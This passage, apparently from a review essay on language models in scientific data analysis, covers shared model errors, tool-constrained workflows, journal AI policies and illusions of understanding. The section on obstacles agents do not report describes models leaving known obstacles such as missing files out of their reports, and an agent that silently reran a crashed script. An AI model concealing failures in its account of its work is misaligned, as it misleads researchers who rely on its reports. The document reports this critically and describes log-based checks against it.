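Asking a second model is a weak safeguard, because different models often made the same mistake. When asked for statistics on river flow, five of the six models averaged the daily measurements by month before looking for extremes. If a river carries 100 units of water a day for 29 days and 3,100 on the day of a flood, its average for the month is 200 units a day, which hides the flood. Several models also converted the units of the simulated data but not those of the observations.

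### Does free code really fail 95% of the time?

The comparison favours the tools. The reference analyses were ESFlow workflows, so a model that picked the right tools and settings would match them automatically. A model that wrote its own code had to make every methodological choice as the reference did, and any difference counted as a failure. In one run classed as plausible but wrong, GPT-5 did not account for coastal grid cells being partly sea, but its averages were within 1% to 2% of the reference values. That is a real mistake, though harmless for some purposes. The models also had to write each script without first looking at the data, and Zhou and colleagues accept that a different prompt would have changed the failure rate.

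Models can do much better when they write and run their own code, as tests by the policy research organisation Mathematica show. *Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026) describes 35 tasks based on the American Community Survey. Some were descriptive, requiring facts about the population, and others were causal, requiring estimates of cause and effect. Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026), in a summary of the work, report that models that could run Python on the data and refine their analysis got between 75% and 92% of the descriptive tasks right. Models differed more on the causal tasks. ChatGPT 5.1 got every causal task right but not every population estimate.

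Population estimates require survey weights, the number of residents each respondent represents. Suppose three respondents have weights of 20, 50 and 130, and only the last has no health insurance. The estimated uninsured share of the population is 130 out of 200, or 65%. A program that ignores the weights still runs, but it prints 33%, the share of respondents who are uninsured.

These success rates are not directly comparable with those in the Earth science study, because the tasks and standards differed. But they make it unlikely that 5% is typical when a model writes code freely. Even with access to data and code, the best model got about one descriptive task in twelve wrong, so access alone does not make a model dependable. Without access, the models made large errors, and the researchers used those runs mainly to check whether a model had memorised the answers.

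Clear data labels helped in both projects. Nigenda and colleagues found that ambiguous variable names and poor documentation made every model less accurate. While developing ESFlow, Zhou and colleagues found that an unclear catalogue entry led every model they tested to choose the wrong variable for evaporation. The problem disappeared after they cut the catalogue to one dataset per variable and added the variable's exact name. In *Toward Automated and Trustworthy Scientific Analysis and Visualization with LLM-Generated Code*, Chakroborti, Ding and Wan (2025) similarly got better scripts from open models by adding the structure of a data file to the prompt, supplying examples of relevant code and letting the models repair errors.

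### Correct tools, wrong settings

All eight plausible errors with the tools were wrong settings entered by o4-mini. In most cases the task asked for the period 1985–1989, and the model entered a list of two years, 1985 and 1989. The tool correctly analysed those two years instead of all five, and because it did not crash, repair could not help.

ESFlow also depends on the tools staying correct. If a new version of the simulation changes a variable's name or units, an old tool may still run but return wrong numbers to everyone who uses it. When the catalogue had no suitable tool for a question, some models tried to answer it by combining other tools.

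Much of the necessary understanding belongs to the people who built the tools, as it belonged to the programmers in Searle's Chinese room. Coastal cells require special treatment, which a specialist has already built into the tool. The model can therefore do reliable work without knowing why they require it, but only in analyses that somebody foresaw.

### Obstacles that an agent does not report

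Checking an analysis is harder if the agent leaves out what went wrong. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in two of the company's tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI describes these as known obstacles. The models therefore left out information they had. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the other tests of their conduct, so a newer model is not necessarily more candid. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

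Suppose an agent has to average rainfall over five years and cannot find the file for the driest year. If it averages the other four without saying so, the result is too high but the report looks complete. In the eye study, one script crashed because it treated vision as a set of categories, although the agent had planned to treat it as a number. The agent corrected the mistake and reported the new results, but did not mention the crash or the rerun in its summary. A reader who tried to reproduce those results with the original script would have failed.

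Software can record such events without relying on the agent's account. If a step fails in ESFlow, the program skips every later step that needs its output, so the gap is visible. When an agent writes its own code, a researcher can compare the agent's report with the log of what ran, and can use a short script to list the files the agent failed to open.

### What each limit costs

Checking by stage takes an expert's time on every analysis. In the eye study, a researcher with six years' experience of clinical data analysis compared the results with the published values and read the code where they differed. Wu and colleagues call this a "verification time-tax" and think it cancels much of the time saved, though they did not measure it in hours. They also had published results to check against, which a researcher with a new question would not have. People with little training in statistics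 are the most likely to want an agent's help, but they are also the least able to check its work.

Tools take the most work at the start. If a team needs 200 hours to build and test a set of tools, and each analysis then takes two hours less to check, the team recovers that time after 100 analyses, or later if the tools need much upkeep. Building them makes sense for a group that produces the same kinds of diagnostics every month, but not for a doctor with a single unusual question. Teams that already have trusted scripts can start with less work, since adding one to ESFlow takes about 10 to 15 extra lines.

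The two limits also work well together. Zhou and colleagues estimate that an analysis normally takes 100 to 300 lines of Python, while a typical ESFlow file has about 15. A scientist can read 15 lines before every run and has a fair chance of noticing that the file lists only two years. However, neither limit shows how much error remains, whereas correcting a measured rate with human labels does.

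Neither limit catches a badly chosen question. Suppose a city wants to know whether a river can supply it through a drought, and an official asks the model for the river's average flow over five years. The model may choose the right tools and enter the right years, and an expert may confirm every line. The average will be correct, but it won't show how low the river falls in its driest weeks, which is what the city needs to know.

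## Rules for use and researchers' own understanding

Journals, funders and professional bodies also limit how researchers use language models. Few forbid machine analysis the way the qualitative researchers' letter does for its own method. Most ask authors to disclose it and take responsibility for the result. They give different reasons for their rules, and those reasons matter when models improve or when someone uses a model for a task the rule-makers did not foresee.

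### What the rules forbid and require

The firmest prohibitions concern authorship and peer review. In January 2023 the journal *Nature* announced that it would not accept a language model as an author, because authors must be accountable for their work and a model cannot be. Researchers could still use models if they disclosed it in the paper. In June 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques, because this could expose confidential applications to outsiders. In 2025 the NIH announced that it would not consider applications that AI had substantially developed. None of these rules prevents researchers from using a model to analyse their data.

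The European Commission's guidelines on generative AI in research, first published in 2024, cover analysis but are not binding. They ask researchers to name any AI tool they used substantially. Using a tool to interpret data can count as substantial use, but using one to polish prose does not. The guidelines also advise against substantial use of AI in peer review.

Stricter standards apply to systematic reviews, which gather and weigh all the studies on a question. A 2025 joint statement by Cochrane and three other organisations that oversee such reviews allows authors to use AI if they can show that it will not undermine the review's rigour. Authors must also report any use in which AI makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a trial is relevant. For survey research, AAPOR's *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), from the American professional body for the field,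 similarly combines a disclosure framework with principles for evaluation and human oversight.

Disclosure rules have had little visible effect. Lin cites an analysis in which about 70% of journals had AI policies, most of which required disclosure. AI-assisted writing kept increasing, authors rarely disclosed it, and it was about as common in journals with a policy as in those without.

Researchers don't always respect the limits on peer review either. More than a quarter of the 1,819 scientists in an OpenAI study had used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), an article in the newspaper China Science Daily. Many journals restrict or forbid this. But software sorted the scientists' messages and nobody read them, so it's unclear how many of these assessments were for a journal.

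### Claims about understanding in publishers' policies

Some organizations justify their rules with claims about what models are. Lin examined the wording of the policies that the publisher SAGE, the Association for Psychological Science (APS) and the American Psychological Association had in April 2026. He approves of their emphasis on disclosure, citation checking and confidentiality, but objects to some of their reasons.

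SAGE and APS state that language models are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this turns a disputed theory about minds into policy and treats critical thinking as something a system either has or lacks. He would ask which task the author gave the model and how reliably the model does that task in documented tests.

SAGE and APS also warn that a model's knowledge may be incomplete because its training data end at a certain date. Lin replies that this depends on whether the system can search for newer material. He cites a test on the scientific literature in which PaperQA2, an agent that finds and reads papers, reached 85.2% precision. Experts with doctoral-level training reached 73.8%, although they had full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions.

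Lin is less convincing about an APS warning that models can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". He takes APS to be treating models as mere text generators, but APS warned only that models can produce such text, and they do. For example, Kosmos presented a one-point difference in membrane fats as a sign that mouse brains adapt to cold, in prose that gave no hint of a problem.

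An author who has to disclose her use of a model and check her citations may not care why the policy requires this, but an editor who has to apply the policy to a new case has more reason to care. Suppose an author used a model to label 10,000 posts and corrected the results with human labels. The correction largely addresses the editor's concern if it is about error, but is irrelevant if the concern is that models cannot think critically.

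### Producing more while understanding less

Another argument for restraint concerns the researcher's comprehension rather than the model's. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), anthropologist Lisa Messeri and cognitive scientist Molly Crockett reviewed what scientists hope to gain from AI. They found four roles that scientists imagine for it.

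- Oracle: it searches and summarises the literature and suggests hypotheses.
- Surrogate: it generates data in place of measurements or human participants.
- Quant: it processes or analyses datasets too large or complex for people.
- Arbiter: it judges the merit of papers and proposals, or predicts which findings will replicate.

Most of the analysis that researchers give to language models belongs to the Quant role, though an agent such as Kosmos is also an Oracle. In each role, scientists hope that AI will be faster and more objective than they are. Messeri and Crockett argue that this hope makes scientists vulnerable to three illusions.

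The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one understands something better than one does. A scientist whose model predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy may think she understands it, but a model can predict accurately without providing an explanation. An extreme example is the network that predicted orbits without Newton's law.

The illusion of exploratory breadth affects a whole field. If AI makes some kinds of research much easier, scientists will do more of them and may come to mistake the questions AI can help with for all the questions worth asking. Researchers in a field with thousands of new studies based on labelled text could easily overlook how few people still spend a year doing fieldwork in a village.

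The illusion of objectivity is the belief that an AI tool has no standpoint, or that it represents every standpoint. In the experiment on market data, all 150 agents fitted a trend line, but most human teams used another method. Someone who saw only the agents' work could mistake the models' usual method for a neutral one.

These illusions can arise even when the model makes no mistakes. Messeri and Crockett write that better models will not remove them and may make them worse, because people trust a more impressive system more readily. Suppose an ecologist learns from a model that is never wrong that road salt is killing the fish in a lake. She can publish this without knowing what would happen if the town used sand instead. She could get the answer from the model, but only by asking, and she is less likely to think of the question if she does not know how salt harms fish. Mathematicians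 who want insight from a proof as well as certainty have a similar concern.

The argument therefore depends on neither premise of the sceptic's case, and could hold even if models comprehend everything and their analyses are perfectly reliable. In a 2024 Scientific American interview, *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, Crockett did say that AI cannot think like a human and that AI tools therefore cannot address qualitative research or research on human thought. That claim is open to the same objections as the qualitative researchers' letter, but the argument about illusions does not rely on it.

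### Instruments and colleagues

Scientists have never understood everything they rely on, and science would have stopped growing long ago if they had been required to. A biologist can use a sequencing machine without being able to build one. The 2015 paper that combined two experiments' measurements of the Higgs boson's mass had more than 5,000 authors, and presumably none of them could have explained every part of both detectors.

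Messeri and Crockett accept much of this. They describe science as a community of knowledge, in which people benefit from others' expertise, and they acknowledge that illusions of understanding arose in such communities long before AI. They therefore have to argue that relying on a model differs in important ways from relying on a colleague.

Unlike a model, a colleague can be expected to understand her own part of the work. A statistician on a medical team can explain her method, tell the doctors when they have asked the wrong question, and answer for her mistakes. If a model takes over her job, the team may have nobody who can do these things. The model can produce an explanation and sometimes an objection, but its explanation can be wrong even when its answer is right, and it does not lose its reputation if the paper fails.

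Another difference is scale. Crockett compares science that relies on a few AI systems to a field planted with one crop, which a single disease can destroy. Two teams that use the same model may make the same mistake, whereas two statisticians will often make different ones. In the eye study, six runs in a row left out the same 184 eyes.

But shared tools caused such problems before language models. Microsoft Excel used to convert the names of some genes, such as SEPT2, into dates. In 2016, researchers examined genetics papers that came with gene lists in Excel files and found these errors in about a fifth of them. Scientists dealt with the problem by checking files for dates and later renaming some genes, without having to give up spreadsheets. This supports both sides, because a widely used tool can spread an error through a whole field, but people can remove the error if they know what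 to look for.

The reply is therefore strongest when researchers treat a model like an instrument, with known error rates for a stated use, and weaker when the model replaces the only person on a team who would have understood the analysis.

### Evidence for the illusions

Several experiments provide evidence for the illusion of explanatory depth. In studies that Messeri and Crockett review, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon felt that they understood it better themselves, although nobody had explained it to them. People who searched the internet for explanations overestimated what they knew, as did students who answered test questions with help from AI. But most of the participants were not scientists working in their own fields, who may be better at judging what they know.

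A direct test would have scientists analyse a dataset with or without a model, rate their understanding of the result, and then predict what would happen if some feature of the data changed. If those who used a model rated their understanding as highly as the others did but predicted less accurately, they would be under the illusion of understanding.

There is evidence that research is exploring a narrower range of topics. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (2024) measured the breadth of a batch of papers by representing each paper as a point and finding how far the points spread. Papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics and prompted less follow-on work. According to Physics World, the version published in *Nature* analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 and found that scientists who used AI were more productive and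 advanced faster in their careers. Using AI may therefore benefit individual scientists while narrowing their field. Most of the period predates language models, but the early data on them fit the pattern.

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a study in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own recent papers. Models without reasoning training produced a narrow range of ideas, while reasoning models explored more widely. No model proposed a null hypothesis, such as that a drug has no effect, unless prompted to. In 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025, null claims became much rarer and the range of ideas shrank after ChatGPT's release. Other things also changed in those years, so the timing does not prove that ChatGPT was the cause. Evans also worked on the study in *Nature*, so the two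 studies are not fully independent.

People also contribute to the narrowing. The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, and they valued ideas that were likely to be true over novel ones. A model trained to please them would presumably learn to suggest safe ideas.

However, the illusion also requires that scientists fail to notice the narrowing, and none of these studies measured what scientists believed about the breadth of their field. There is even less evidence for the illusion of objectivity. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people trusted AI more on tasks described as objective, but these do not show that scientists think a model has no standpoint.

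### What scientists check

Three studies from late 2026 describe how scientists use AI and what they do with its answers. An AI developer was involved in each.

The smallest study, *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, reports interviews with 17 scientists by Ai2, a non-profit AI laboratory. The scientists wanted to be able to validate results, keep data private, recognise bias, see how an agent had worked and know who was accountable. Several checked models' answers against the original publications. They worried about subtle errors in confident answers and about tools that find only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. These scientists, at least, did not assume that AI has no standpoint. But they came from a network that Ai2 had built through earlier surveys, and they may have thought about the subject more than most scientists.

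Checking a paper that an agent cites is easier than finding one it left out. Ai2 therefore suggests testing whether agents overlook contradictory evidence, use only permitted files, and follow the field's methods.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who used ChatGPT. All three work for OpenAI or receive payment from it. The scientists had signed up for a free research plan, so they were probably keener on AI than average. They asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer after about a third of their requests. Within the same type of task, they did this more often when a request needed more scientific expertise.

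The figure measures scientists' involvement, not how many answers they checked. A scientist may run the code or look up the paper without sending another message, so the two thirds of answers with no follow-up may still have been checked. A request to shorten a paragraph counts as a follow-up even though it involves no checking. The figure is reassuring mainly because involvement rose with the difficulty of the science.

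Liao and colleagues also surveyed 251 of the users, who estimated that AI let them work almost twice as fast. But about 45% said that having to check or correct its answers limited its value. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville distrusts the speed estimates because people are bad at judging their own productivity.

*科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that scientists asked ChatGPT to propose a research question in about 23% of the messages about ideas. In about 71%, they supplied a problem or an idea themselves. The scientists therefore usually chose the direction, but a model that refines thousands of ideas in the same way could still make those ideas more alike.

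The third study, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, comes from Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. It includes a survey of 637 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking AI outputs. For 46%, checking took more than a quarter of the time saved, or more than an hour and 45 minutes for someone who saves seven hours.

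About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. They also reported a shift towards safer questions, which fits the evidence of narrowing. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, so frequent users of AI may be over-represented.

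OpenAI described a similar bottleneck in a July 2026 report on scientists who used coding agents to improve research software. The agents handled well-defined requests well but could not reliably judge whether their work was scientifically valid. People had to check that, and checking became the slowest part of the work.

The features that make scientists willing to rely on an agent don't always make it reliable. In *From Overload to Insights* (2026), participants were willing to rely on an agent that cited its sources, explained what it was doing and let them intervene. Citations help because a reader can look them up, and a plan helps if someone reads it before the agent starts, but an explanation alone is weaker evidence of reliability.

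### Different grounds, different rules

Different reasons for restricting models lead to different rules, even for a single task. Suppose a team preparing a systematic review has 8,000 abstracts and wants a model to decide which are relevant. People will then read the full text of every paper the model selects.

| Ground for the restriction | Rule for this task | What would justify relaxing it |
|---|---|---|
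| Models lack comprehension | A person judges every abstract | Evidence that the model comprehends |
| Measured error | The model decides if it misses few enough relevant papers in a test | A better test result |
| Missing checks | The model may select papers but not discard them | A way to check the discarded ones |
| Accountability | The model decides if a named person answers for the result | A change in who can be held responsible |

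The first rule ignores accuracy. It would allow a tired assistant who understands every abstract but misses one relevant paper in ten, and forbid a model that misses one in a hundred. A concern about comprehension matters more when nobody can measure the errors. Sadeghi, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and challenges of generative AI in the research lifecycle*, warn of "surface-level reasoning" in current systems. Such a weakness is a good reason for caution with an unfamiliar kind of evidence, but here the team can test whether it causes mistakes.

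Measuring the errors takes more work than it may seem. Suppose the model discards 7,700 abstracts, and the team reads a random 500 of them and finds none that are relevant. At 95% confidence, there could still be about 45 relevant papers among the 7,700. That is far too many if the finished review would include only 100 papers. The team could instead test the model on an older review whose relevant papers are known, but that review has to be similar to the new one, and the model may have seen it in training.

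A rule for using a model can depend on whether someone would catch its mistakes. If the model selects an irrelevant paper, someone will notice when reading the full text, but nobody will look again at a relevant paper it discards. The team could therefore accept the model's selections and have a person, or a second method that makes different mistakes, check the papers it discarded. This saves less time, but the team doesn't need to estimate the model's error rate.

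*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) treats as separate questions whether people can see what an agent did, whether anyone is responsible for it, and whether others can verify the result. A complete log of the agent's actions does not make anyone responsible for them, and a person who signs the paper may be unable to verify the result. Hosseini, Murad and Resnik suggest that research teams appoint an "AI guarantor" to oversee AI-assisted contributions and take responsibility for their integrity. The role would be useful only if the guarantor had the time and skill to check the work.

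Courts have treated responsibility similarly. When an airline's chatbot gave a customer false information, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for itself. After lawyers in an American case cited decisions that a model had invented, some courts required lawyers to disclose any use of AI. Lin points out that such orders don't target the specific risk, which is fabricated sources. Requiring lawyers to confirm that each cited case exists would address that risk directly, whether a person or a model wrote the brief.

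A requirement for human oversight can also fail if it does not say how people should work with the model. Lin describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only two percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a later trial, doctors and the model first assessed each case separately, and the model then combined the two assessments. The doctors were 82% to 85% accurate, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

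None of these four grounds addresses Messeri and Crockett's concern. Even if a model comprehended the abstracts, made hardly any mistakes and worked under a guarantor who checked everything, a student who used it would still not learn to judge a trial. An early-career biologist interviewed by Ai2 deliberately limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach. Another interviewee doubted that a correct result was enough if the researcher had learned nothing from producing it.

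A rule based on this concern would depend on the person as well as the task. Messeri and Crockett consider the risk low when a researcher uses AI to write code that she could have written herself, given enough time. A supervisor who has screened abstracts for 20 years could therefore leave most of them to a well-tested model. She might still ask a new student to screen a few hundred without the model, then explain each decision that differed from the model's.
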